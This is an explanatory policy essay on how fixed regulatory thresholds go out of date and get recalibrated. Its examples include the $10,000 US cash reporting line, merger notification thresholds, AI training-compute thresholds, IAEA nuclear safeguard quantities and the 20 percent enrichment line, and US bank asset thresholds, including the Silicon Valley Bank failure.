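# Recalibrating Fixed Regulatory Thresholds as Technology and Markets Change

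## How a fixed threshold goes out of date

A regulatory threshold is a number in a rule at which a duty, a restriction or closer supervision begins. A US bank that handles more than $10,000 in cash for one customer in a day must report it to the government. Companies planning a merger above a certain dollar value must first notify the antitrust authorities. Other laws set thresholds for kilograms of plutonium, a bank's total assets, or the amount of computation used to train an artificial intelligence model. In most of these cases, lawmakers use a quantity they can measure as a proxy for the risk they are worried about. Banks must report large cash deposits, for example, because drug dealers make a lot of them.

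If nobody updates a fixed threshold, the rule's effect changes as prices, markets and technology change, even though its text stays the same. Political scientists call this policy drift. Recalibration means changing the threshold's value, or the formula behind it, while the rule is in force.

### Why rules use numbers

A rule can rely on judgment instead of a fixed number, and US law against money laundering uses both. A bank must file a suspicious activity report when it identifies a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more. It must also file a currency transaction report on cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not it suspects anything. The cash rule is much easier to follow. A teller or software can apply it without judging the customer, the bank can tell in advance whether it complies, and two customers with the same deposit get the same treatment.

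Banks seem to care a lot about how simple a fixed threshold is to apply. The law lets them exempt some business customers from cash reports, but for many of those customers the bank must work out whether more than half of the firm's revenue comes from disqualifying activities, and check again every year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed banks for *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Large and regional banks said they made little use of the exemptions because deciding who qualified took more time, cost more and carried more legal risk than filing the reports.

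A numerical threshold is both over-inclusive, catching cases that do not pose the risk, and under-inclusive, missing cases that do. Food and beverage retailers appeared on 8.7 million of the cash reports filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, more than any other industry that filers named. Law enforcement agencies accessed 1.8 percent of those reports in 2023. Most of the reports presumably record grocers depositing cash from sales. A dealer who deposits $9,000 once without drawing suspicion generates no report.

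### The value, the quantity and the link

Three parts of a threshold can go stale separately: the value, the quantity it measures, and the link between that quantity and the risk.

The change in a threshold's real value is the easiest to see. Ten thousand dollars bought far more in 1972, when the Treasury chose that figure, than it does now.

A threshold can go out of date because it measures the wrong quantity, even if its value is still right. Customers who wanted to avoid a cash report learned to split a deposit into pieces below $10,000, a practice known as structuring. In response, the Treasury required banks in 1987 to add up related transactions over the business day, so the same $10,000 figure now applied to a daily total. Changing how banks total cash transactions doesn't help when payments move out of cash altogether, as some did when people switched to cards during the COVID-19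 pandemic.

Trouble with the link is harder to spot, as a separate US threshold shows. Since 1995, financial institutions have had to record certain information about money transfers of $3,000 or more and pass it along the payment chain. The investment writer Michael Gayed (2026), in *Regulators Dropped the $250 Transfer Rule*, calculates that the threshold would need to be about $6,621 today to keep its original reach. Yet in 2020 the Federal Reserve and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that runs these rules, proposed cutting it to $250 for cross-border transfers. FinCEN had examined roughly 2,000 suspicious activity reports that it tied to potential terrorist financing. The reports covered about 1.29 million transfers, with a median of about $255. Several commenters replied that the threshold should rise with inflation, and the agencies withdrew the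 proposal in November 2026.

Both sides had a point. Inflation had cut the threshold's real value by more than half, and the transfers that concerned FinCEN were far below it. The $255 median shows that a $3,000 threshold misses most of the transfers in that sample, but it doesn't show that small transfers are riskier than large ones, since most remittances are small. Raising the threshold to match inflation would have restored its real value but excluded even more of these transfers.

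### One frozen threshold and one indexed one

The Bank Secrecy Act, the statute behind the cash report, told the Treasury to require reports that would be highly useful to investigators but did not set a dollar threshold. The Treasury chose $10,000 in a regulation it finalized in 1972, and the figure has not changed since. GAO estimated that the inflation-adjusted equivalent was about $72,880 in 2023. It would be roughly $80,400 in September 2026, based on a rise in the consumer price index from an average of about 304.7 in 2023 to the 336.3 that Gayed gives for that month.

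The loss of reach follows a simple formula. If the measured quantity grows at a rate g each year, a threshold fixed at T has, after t years, the reach that

T/(1+g)^t

had at the start. Between 1972 and 2023 US consumer prices rose about 7.3-fold, or close to 3.97 percent a year for 51 years. So the $10,000 line had by 2023 the reach of 10,000/(1.0397)^51, about $1,370 in the money of 1972. Multiplying by the same factor instead of dividing gives the figure that would have kept the original reach, which is GAO's $72,880. At that rate of growth a threshold loses half its reach in about 18 years. If the measured quantity doubles every year, it takes one.

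Annual cash report filings rose from 12.9 million in fiscal year 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023. Inflation is probably part of the reason, but GAO reports that bank staff also credited software that is better at spotting related transactions. The effect of adjusting the threshold is clearer because it can be estimated from the reports themselves. A threshold that had kept up with prices would have removed at least 90 percent of cash reports in every year since 2014. Even a $20,000 threshold would have removed 65 percent of those filed in 2023, so most reports must concern sums between the current threshold and $20,000. A FinCEN analysis that GAO published in 2020 gave the same percentage for 2018.

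Merger notification thresholds, by contrast, are updated every year. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, parties to a large enough deal must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before they complete it. In 2000 Congress ordered that the thresholds be adjusted each year by the change in gross national product (the money value of what a country's residents produce in a year), as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *2026 HSR Merger Notification Thresholds and Fees Announced* (2026). Tying a threshold to a published series so that it moves automatically is called indexing. The original $50 million threshold was $126.4 million in 2025 and is $133.9 million in 2026, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Revises Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds for 2026* (2026).

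The merger threshold is indexed to gross national product, which grows with real output as well as prices, so the threshold stays roughly constant relative to the size of the economy. If Congress had indexed it to consumer prices instead, the original $50 million threshold would still be below $100 million, and the agencies would be reviewing many more deals.

### Why investigators defend the $10,000 line

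An estimated 76 percent of the law enforcement agencies with direct access to cash reports told GAO that a higher threshold would hurt their ability to fight crime. About half thought a lower one would help them. Investigators search the reports as a database, and nearly half of the agencies do so as standard practice in every case. A report may name the person who carried the money in when the bank's own records name only the business. The threshold also helps expose people who try to avoid it. Criminals split their deposits to stay under $10,000, banks notice, and the resulting suspicious activity reports flag more than 900,000 instances of this structuring a year. Homeland Security investigators added that changing the threshold would make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about it.

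However, agencies used FinCEN's portal to access only about 5.4 percent of the 167 million cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023, and 64 percent of the agencies said that suspicious activity reports would have served about as efficiently. The access figures could be too high or too low, because a bulk download counts as access even if nobody reads the file, while a glance at a summary screen is not counted. The criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service disputed GAO's reading and said that a higher threshold would seriously damage their work. But the agencies do not pay for the reports to be prepared. FinCEN's estimates imply that each report costs the filer about $3.40, while some banks and credit unions put the cost between $10 and $81. For 20.9 million reports, the total would be between $71 million and $1.7 billion a year, though the top of the range rests on a single institution's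 guess.

The argument dates back to at least 1994, when GAO concluded in *Money Laundering* that the government could cut the number of cash reports substantially without jeopardizing law enforcement, and that the volume of reports was making them hard to analyze. FinCEN looked at raising the threshold in 2004 and asked for views again in 2019, but neither effort changed it.

Congress is closer to acting than it was, but the bills are modest. The House bill, the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), would raise the threshold from $10,000 to $30,000 and then adjust it for consumer prices every five years. It cleared the House Financial Services Committee by 30 votes to 24 in January 2026, according to the small-bank lobby ICBA (2026), and went to the full House in March. The Senate counterpart, the *STREAMLINE Act*, has the same $30,000 figure and was still in committee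 when the bill tracker PolicySoup summarized it. Credit unions have also lobbied to attach the change to the annual defense bill, as America's Credit Unions reported in *Supporting CTR/SAR modernizations, MBL relief in House NDAA*. After inflation, $30,000 today is worth a little over a third of what $10,000 was worth in 1972, and indexing from there would make the rest of the loss permanent.

The Treasury can change the figure without any of these bills because it is set in the department's own regulation. Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee (2026) made that case in June and urged FinCEN to include an increase in a rule it was already writing. When members of both parties pressed FinCEN's director in July, she said that senior Treasury officials might act, according to Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026). By mid-September, Treasury Secretary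 Scott Bessent was saying that higher thresholds were under consideration, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

### Training compute

For AI models, the usual proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. (FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip.) A language model's training compute is commonly approximated as six times the number of adjustable parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Laws in the European Union, some US states and South Korea set thresholds in this unit. Developers can estimate training compute before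 training starts, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. As developers use more compute, a fixed threshold covers more models, just as inflation pushes more deposits over a fixed cash threshold. But algorithmic efficiency, the capability obtained from a given amount of training compute, also rises, so developers can later build an equally capable model while staying under the threshold. Raising the threshold to keep pace with growing compute use would exempt more of those models.

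### Ways to change a threshold

| Method | Who has to act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| New statute | The legislature | The number stays |
| Agency rule | The agency that holds the power, usually after public comment | The number stays |
| Delegated act | The European Commission, which can change non-essential parts of an EU law unless Parliament or the Council objects | The number stays |
| Scheduled review | An agency or commission, by a date in the law | The deadline passes and the number stays |
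| Automatic index | A statistical office publishes the series, and an agency does the sum | The formula still requires the change |
| Threshold relative to the whole field, such as "the ten largest firms" | Whoever collects the data and ranks the field | The line still moves with the field |

A legal deadline did not produce a timely review of the cash report's threshold. A law that took effect in January 2021 gave the Treasury a year to review the threshold, including whether to tie it to inflation, and to report to Congress. The report had not appeared by July 2024. FinCEN officials said competing priorities had delayed a companion review of the reporting process. The House bill of 2026 orders the Treasury to carry out the same reviews, which suggests they were still unfinished. The FTC published new merger thresholds every year over the same period.

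An agency's power to change a threshold can also work in only one direction. FinCEN has not changed the national cash threshold for decades, but in September 2026 it renewed an order that requires certain money services businesses near the Mexican border to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. The order covers parts of eight counties and expires in March 2027, according to Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026).

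Indexing a threshold to prices avoids the problem of inaction, but it corrects only the threshold's value, and only at intervals. If prices rise 3 percent a year, a threshold that the Treasury updates every five years loses about 14 percent of its real value before each update. A relative threshold, such as "the ten largest firms," needs no price index. However, a firm cannot be sure whether it is covered without knowing what its rivals are doing, and the rule always covers ten firms, however safe or dangerous the whole field has become.

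## Nuclear safeguards: significant quantities and the 20 percent enrichment line

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, has used the same thresholds since the late 1970s. Inflation doesn't erode a threshold in kilograms of plutonium, and the physics behind the figures hasn't changed. But knowledge about weapons has spread, and reactor developers now want large amounts of a fuel once used mostly in small research reactors. If the figures are out of date, they cover too little, the opposite of the problem with the $10,000 cash threshold.

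### What a significant quantity does

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded, after allowing for unavoidable processing losses. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. For enriched uranium, the agency counts only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. The significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 percent of the isotope, and 75 kilograms in low-enriched uranium, which the agency assumes a state would have to enrich further before using it in a weapon.

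These are goals for inspectors, not limits on states. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections whose technical aim is to detect promptly any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. Under the standard agreement, the agency decides how much that is. A state may own tonnes of plutonium as long as inspectors can account for it, but secretly diverting one kilogram breaks its agreement just as diverting ten does.

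The figures determine how much inspection a site gets. Heinonen (2017), a former head of the agency's safeguards department, describes an inspection goal with two parts, quantity and timeliness. To meet the quantity goal, inspectors must do enough to conclude that no significant quantity has gone missing over an accounting period, usually a year. To meet the timeliness goal, they check periodically for sudden diversion. The agency gives more weight to quantity. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, describes the combined aim as inspecting often enough that nobody can divert a significant quantity between inspections. The IAEA now also tailors its approach to each state as a whole, but it kept the same quantities when it revised the glossary in 2022.

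### Provisional figures from the 1970s

*The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) traces the International Atomic Energy Agency's plutonium and highly enriched uranium figures to a 1967 United Nations document. The agency's expert panel, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, recommended the significant quantities. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes the panel's 1977 numbers as provisional guidelines for planning inspections.

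*US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles* (Shea and Smith, 1978), a declassified memo to the commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how American officials settled on their position. A State Department cable of October 1977 had proposed goals of 8, 25 and 75 kilograms. Nobody had done a formal study to arrive at these criteria or rigorously checked that they were consistent with each other. The drafters would also have accepted 100 kilograms instead of 75 for low-enriched uranium. The NRC had asked for a supporting report, but the other agencies thought there was no time because they wanted a position on record before talks in Europe. This is evidence about the American endorsement of the figures, and the experts behind the 1967 document may have been more careful.

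The drafters and the NRC's staff disagreed about what the goals were for. The drafters wanted to base the figures on the risk, even though inspectors could not yet meet them everywhere, because the shortfall would show where the agency needed more money and better instruments. The NRC's staff thought inspectors should be able to reach a goal by some foreseeable means. They doubted any country with a large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, could meet the 8-kilogram goal. They also worried that people would take the goals to mean that smaller thefts didn't matter.

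### The call for an eightfold cut

In August 1994, soon after German authorities seized smuggled nuclear material believed to come from Russia, Cochran and Paine asked the IAEA to cut its significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. Their report for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, compared the agency's figures with the amounts at which the NRC applies its strictest security rules to American companies. They published a revised version the following April.

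| Material | IAEA significant quantity | Cochran and Paine's proposal | NRC's strictest security rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 1 kg | 2 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | 1 kg | 2 kg |
| Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | 25 kg | 3 kg | 5 kg |
| Uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium | 75 kg | No change proposed | Not covered |

The NRC's rule is a single formula for mixtures. The strictest requirements apply when

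(grams of uranium-235) + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium) ≥ 5,000

where the uranium-235 counts only if it is in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more.

SAGSI's figures are for a first explosive made by a state without nuclear weapons. Cochran and Paine's main argument was that those states include Japan and Germany, which have advanced nuclear industries, and that by the 1990s much once-secret knowledge was in the open literature. They also thought a goal should be well below the amount needed for one weapon, because a state might take material from more than one site.

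The comparison with the American rules is less persuasive than it looks, because the NRC's formula sets how heavily a company must guard and track its material at its own expense. An international inspector has to show that a government has not removed material from its own plants, and it is harder to rule out the removal of two kilograms than of eight.

Some weapons experts agreed that the plutonium figure was too high. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government, wanted it cut to at most four kilograms. William Quirk of Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, favored a reduction if it was economically feasible. The US Energy Department had just lowered its estimate of the plutonium needed for a small weapon to four kilograms, and Moore cites a 2021 Los Alamos report for the same figure. Carson Mark, a former head of weapons design at Los Alamos, called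 a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake" because it wasn't clear that terrorists could match skilled designers. His point about terrorists is fair, but the IAEA's inspections are mainly a check on governments.

Later support for the full eightfold cut is thin. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's study repeats it only by restating the earlier Natural Resources Defense Council work. The center published another report in 2021 that called the agency's benchmarks long outdated, according to Al Jazeera's *Iran nuclear deal*. Moore warns of an arguable "hole" in the system but does not propose a new number. So there is decent support for a plutonium figure of about four kilograms, and much less for one kilogram.

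### How well the replies hold up

IAEA spokesman David Kyd told the *Wall Street Journal* in 1994 that the agency had known for some time that its figures were high. In the agency's formal answer, Bruno Pellaud, the deputy director general in charge of safeguards, wrote that it had reviewed the values repeatedly, taking account of the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspections, and had never found enough reason to change them.

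The figures include an allowance for material lost in processing, as their defenders point out, but it probably can't explain the whole gap. If 4 kilograms is enough for a weapon, an 8-kilogram threshold would allow for losing half the material, and Cochran and Paine argue that a significant fraction of such losses is recoverable. Moore attributes the difference between the American and international figures to different assumptions about the adversary, and the spread of knowledge has made those assumptions less safe.

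The agency also says the figures are planning goals. Pellaud described detection as a continuum, with some chance of catching a diversion of any size. If so, a state couldn't take 7.9 kilograms without risking detection. But this doesn't justify a goal of eight kilograms, since an agency that planned around four would inspect more. People outside the agency also treat eight kilograms as the amount needed for one bomb, so they may underestimate how many bombs a stockpile could produce.

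Cost is a more serious objection. In 1994 the IAEA had about 200 inspectors for some 1,000 facilities in 60 countries and spent $68 million a year on inspections. Kyd said the bill could easily double if the agency had to account for losses at lower levels. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium figure would require inspections about twice as often. I treat that as a rough guide, because inspection timing also depends on how fast a state could turn the material into a weapon, which a new threshold wouldn't change. An extra $68 million would have been a small sum for the agency's 121 member governments together, but a large one for the agency itself, which Moore calls chronically underfunded.

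Plant operators would also pay. Marilyn Meigs of BNFL Inc., the American arm of a British company that reprocessed nuclear fuel, said that refitting plants to measure smaller quantities would be too expensive for anyone to do. She accused the council of wanting to shut the industry down, and Cochran did say that the world would be better off without weapon-usable material in commerce.

Measurement is a harder problem than money. Suppose inspectors want a 95 percent chance of noticing a loss and at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the least demanding combination in the 1977 cable. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the smallest loss they can set as a goal is about

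3.3σ

An 8-kilogram goal therefore requires σ below about 2.4 kilograms. At a plant that handles 700 kilograms of plutonium a year, which Cochran and Paine describe as small, that is 0.35 percent of the annual flow. A 1-kilogram goal would require about 0.04 percent, and a larger plant would need greater precision. More frequent stocktaking helps, because less material passes through between counts, but it interrupts production. Cameras and seals add some assurance where the accounts alone are too imprecise.

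A lower goal would therefore achieve little at the largest plants, where the NRC's staff doubted that inspectors could meet even the existing one. It could do more at smaller sites, where better accounting is feasible. Measurement limits are a good reason not to promise to detect one kilogram everywhere, but they don't change how much plutonium is dangerous.

The agency seems to have kept the figures stable by choice rather than neglect. It reviewed them several times, and in the mid-1990s it was also working on ways to detect undeclared nuclear activities, which a lower threshold at declared plants would not reveal. But the glossary defines the figures only by what a weapon might require, while Pellaud's letter shows that cost also helped keep them unchanged, so a reader relying on the glossary alone could mistake 8 kilograms for a purely technical estimate.

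SAGSI could recommend new figures and the agency could adopt them without amending the treaty. But the agency would have to revise inspection arrangements with individual states, and its members would have to fund the extra work. "We are in the hands of our member states," Kyd said, and those members include the governments whose plants would face more inspections.

### How 20 percent became the line

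The 20 percent line began as half of a rule. After President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, the United States prepared to export research reactors, which perform better with more highly enriched fuel. In 1954 Lawrence Hafstad, the Atomic Energy Commission's director of reactor development, drew on advice from Los Alamos to recommend a ceiling of 20 percent. IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, recounts that he also wanted to limit how much uranium between 10 and 20 percent any one country could hold. The limit, in kilograms of uranium, was

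2 / C^1.7

where C is the enrichment as a fraction. A country could have 100 kilograms at 10 percent enrichment, but only 31 kilograms at 20 percent.

Early exports followed both the quantity limit and the 20 percent enrichment limit. The United States later abandoned the quantity limit, and for a time during the Cold War it ignored the enrichment limit too. The United States and the Soviet Union exported reactors and weapon-grade fuel for them to about forty states without nuclear weapons. The 20 percent limit returned for new exports after India's first nuclear test in 1974, but the quantity limit did not.

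American security rules developed in a similar way. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), writing in *Science*, report that the Atomic Energy Commission exempted any quantity of uranium below 20 percent from its domestic security rules after a study in the mid-1960s. The NRC adopted 20 percent as the lower limit for weapon-usable uranium in 1979. The reasons are unclear because the details remain classified, but Kemp and colleagues suggest that officials saw little danger in the small amounts used by research reactors, and that the industry panel advising them expected plutonium to become the main reactor fuel.

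In the 1977 cable, American officials put the international line at 10 percent but were prepared to accept 20. The NRC's staff argued for 20 because domestic rules already used it and the cable gave no reason to differ. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025), Edwin Lyman, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, cites the declassified cable in calling for an international review. The cable shows that the line was open to argument, but it is weak evidence that 20 percent was unsafe, since its drafters would have accepted either figure.

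The choice has a large effect on inspections. At 19.75 percent enrichment, a significant quantity is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 380 kilograms of uranium. At 20 percent, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or 125 kilograms of uranium. The amount inspectors aim to detect therefore falls by two-thirds between two nearly identical materials.

### The dispute over new reactor fuel

Most commercial reactors use fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 percent. Many newer designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, which Kemp and colleagues define as uranium with between 10 and 20 percent uranium-235. Most designers favor 19.75 percent, just below the 20 percent limit, because higher enrichment makes a reactor easier to design. They are responding to the threshold, much like depositors who illegally stay under $10,000 to avoid a report, although the designers are complying with the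 law.

The new reactors need far more of this fuel than the research reactors of the 1950s did. Kemp and colleagues write that many designs need hundreds to thousands of kilograms, so a single reactor might contain enough for a weapon. They estimate that uranium becomes practical for weapons at an enrichment of about 12 percent. Uranium's properties have not changed since 1954, but the quantities have grown, and the rules no longer include Hafstad's limit on quantity.

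The article called for a new study by the US weapons laboratories, reviewed by outside experts. It argued that a limit of 10 to 12 percent for power reactor fuel would balance risks and benefits. If developers kept using higher enrichments, the article recommended that large amounts of HALEU receive Category I protection, which requires operators to prevent theft. HALEU currently receives at most Category II protection, which aims to detect theft early.

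The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, replied that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. That record is reassuring about research reactors but less so about power reactors, which hold far more fuel. The society also objected, reasonably, that a preferred limit had been proposed before the requested study was done. It opposed any change by the United States alone and wanted the IAEA involved. International agreement would make a new limit more effective, although the 20 percent line started as American export policy.

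Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, found the technical case unconvincing and argued that any limit should come from weighing risks against benefits. They thought a lower ceiling would have real costs for nuclear technology, whereas Kemp and colleagues expected only modest economic consequences for many designs. The Verge's *Next generation nuclear energy reactors security weapons proliferation risk* reports that the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying organization, saw no new information that should discourage HALEU's use. The institute had a stake in the matter, having urged the government in 2018 to make more than a hundred tons of HALEU available each year by the late 2020s. Congress later provided more than $3 billion for fuel supply, some of which also covers ordinary low-enriched uranium.

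The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, responded for the government. In *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*, Hruby (2025) wrote that the agency was finalizing plans to commission a report from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. She added that NNSA had regularly evaluated HALEU's risks but the reports were largely classified. No findings from the planned report appear to have been published by early December 2026.

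Without those reports, outsiders can't tell whether officials have neglected the 20 percent line or reviewed it and decided to keep it. The public record looks more like neglect here than it does for the 8-kilogram figure, because the government dropped half of the original rule and has not published a full explanation. Lyman (2025) argues in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* that the risks of moving to HALEU have still not received adequate consideration. He proposes setting a quantity at which the strictest protection begins, which would restore something like the dropped half of the rule.

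The NRC could set such a quantity for American reactors through its own rulemaking, and operators would pay for the extra security. A lower enrichment ceiling would cost developers more, since some would have to redesign their reactors. The IAEA would need support from its member states to change its dividing line, and they would also have to fund the additional inspections.

A growing number of organizations have a reason to keep the line at 20 percent. Federal laws direct the Energy Department to support HALEU development, as GAO notes. In *DNN Sentinel* (2026), NNSA's nonproliferation office describes diluting surplus highly enriched uranium to make HALEU for industry, so the agency that planned to commission the risk study also helps supply the fuel. In July 2026 the Energy Department made a third round of conditional HALEU allocations, for a NASA mission to Mars and a small reactor for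 the US Air Force, according to World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026).

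## Asset thresholds for US banks

Thresholds in US banking law are fixed dollar amounts, so inflation and economic growth push more banks over them, just as they push more cash deposits over the $10,000 threshold. Congress made its biggest change to a bank threshold in 2018, when it raised one from $50 billion to $250 billion. An increase to about $69 billion would have kept pace with the economy.

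These figures refer to a bank's total assets, mainly the loans it has made and the securities it owns. Larger banks face stricter rules on capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) and liquidity (the cash and easily sold assets a bank uses to repay depositors who withdraw). They also undergo stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. Total assets are easy to measure, but they are a poor measure of how risky the loans are or how quickly depositors might leave.

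### From $50 billion to $250 billion

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to apply stricter standards to bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with at least $50 billion in assets. Congress wrote the figure into the statute and did not index it.

Some of the people responsible for the rule soon thought the $50 billion threshold was too low. Daniel Tarullo, the Fed governor who then led its work on regulation, suggested in 2014 that stress tests should start at $100 billion. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the Dodd-Frank Act is named after, also said publicly that $50 billion was too low, before he joined the board of Signature Bank in June 2015.

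Banks objected mainly to using asset size alone as the measure. In July 2017 the American Bankers Association welcomed a House bill that would have replaced the "arbitrary" $50 billion threshold with a Fed review of each institution's size, interconnectedness, global activity and complexity (ABA Banking Journal, 2017). The association objected to regulatory "cliffs," where a bank that grows slightly past a threshold faces much the same rules as a far larger one. It also backed a Senate bill that would have let the Fed exempt banks above $50 billion that it judged not to be systemically important (*Sens. Perdue, McCaskill Introduce Bill Reforming SIFI Designation*, ABA Banking Journal, 2017).

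In the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act of 2018, Congress kept the asset test but raised the threshold. The stricter standards apply automatically to banks with at least $250 billion in assets. The Fed may apply them to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion if it sees a reason to. Nearly all of them ended for banks with less than $100 billion.

Official data show how little of this was an adjustment for growth. The Bureau of Economic Analysis puts nominal GDP, the money value of a year's output, at about $15.05 trillion in 2010 and $20.66 trillion in 2018. Indexed to that series, the original threshold would have been

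$50 billion × 20.66 / 15.05 = $68.6 billion

Growth therefore explains about $19 billion of the $200 billion increase, and consumer prices alone would explain less than $8 billion. This comparison somewhat understates growth's share, because the Fed kept its discretion over banks with assets of $100 billion or more. If $100 billion is taken as the new threshold, growth accounts for more than a third of the increase.

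The rest reflected a new judgment about which banks were dangerous. Supporters of the bill argued that regional banks mostly take deposits and make loans, do little foreign business or trading, and could fail without endangering the financial system. One supporter, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) chief executive Greg Becker, submitted testimony to the Senate in 2015, when SVB had about $40 billion in assets. He wrote that banks like his posed no systemic risk and that the stricter standards would divert resources from lending to young companies. The news site The Lever later counted more than $500,000 in federal lobbying by the bank from 2015 to 2018. Lobbying disclosures show that a bank tried to influence Congress, but not how much difference it made.

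Opponents, led by Senator Elizabeth Warren, said Congress was loosening rules for banks that had needed public money in 2008. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would slightly raise the small chance of a large bank failing in any given year. The Senate passed it 67 to 31.

The agencies then had to decide how to treat the banks in the middle. In 2019 the Fed, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, sorted large banks into four categories. Category I contains the global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the wider financial system. Category II starts at $700 billion in assets, Category III at $250 billion and Category IV at $100 billion. A smaller bank can also enter Category II or III if, for example, it does a lot of business across borders or relies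 heavily on short-term funding from financial markets. These additional criteria partly addressed the complaint that assets were a poor proxy for risk.

Lael Brainard, the only Fed governor to vote against the rules, said they went beyond what the law required and weakened safeguards that had not yet been through a full economic cycle.

### Silicon Valley Bank

SVB had $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. That was more than four times the $50 billion Dodd-Frank threshold, and well over twice the $86 billion it would have reached by then if Congress had indexed it to nominal GDP. But it was below the new $250 billion threshold, so SVB was in Category IV. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were above the insured limit. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of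 all deposits. Regulators closed the bank the next morning.

Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led its review of SVB's failure, which the Fed published in April 2023. He blamed SVB's managers first, and then the Fed's supervisors, who had been slow to see how serious the problems were and to make the bank fix them. He also concluded that the 2019 rules and less assertive supervision had made things worse. Under the older rules, SVB would have had to meet the full liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. By the review's estimate, SVB would have been about 9 percent short of the requirement in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. Under the 2019 rules, the ratio did not apply to SVB, and the bank's first Fed stress test was not due until 2024.

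Michelle Bowman, then a Fed governor and now Barr's successor, and Randal Quarles, who had overseen the 2019 changes, rejected the idea that looser rules were to blame. A fair amount of evidence supports them. Supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against SVB when it failed, about three times the usual number for similar banks, and could have acted on them without a new rule. In the Fed's stress tests at the time, interest rates fell during a recession, so an earlier test would probably have missed the danger. Liquidity rules are also not designed for a bank that loses a quarter of its deposits in a day.

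But the estimated shortfall is hard to dismiss. A bank that fails a liquidity requirement in December has to tell its supervisor and change its plans, so SVB might have raised cash before its customers panicked. It's unclear whether raising cash earlier would have saved the bank.

The aftermath of SVB's failure also weakened the argument for the higher threshold. In 2018 Congress had removed banks the size of SVB and Signature Bank from the automatic rules on the view that they were unlikely to threaten the financial system. Signature, with about $110 billion in assets, failed two days after SVB. The Treasury, the Fed and the FDIC then invoked the systemic risk exception to protect all deposits at both banks, including those above the insured limit. Both banks would have remained above a threshold indexed to growth.

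### The FDIC's index

In November 2025, the FDIC adopted *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds*, a rule that updated several of the agency's thresholds once and set a formula to keep most of them current. It took effect on January 1, 2026. The rule mostly concerns smaller banks, and its stated purpose is to stop inflation alone from bringing them under rules meant for larger ones.

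| What the threshold triggers | Before | From January 2026 | Basis for the new figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual independent audit | $500 million in assets | $1 billion | Number of banks covered |
| Management and auditor reports on financial controls | $1 billion in assets | $5 billion | Share of banks covered |
| Disclosure of loans to insiders, if 10 percent of capital is not lower | $5 million | $10 million | Consumer prices since 1997 |

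The second row shows by far the largest change, and inflation explains little of it. The FDIC had last set that threshold in 2005. Adjusting for consumer prices since then would have raised it from $1 billion to about $1.6 billion, and adjusting for nominal GDP would have raised it to about $2.4 billion. The agency acknowledged that it had used other considerations. It noted that the old requirement had covered about 7 percent of banks both in 1993 and after the 2005 change, and that a $5 billion threshold would restore that share.

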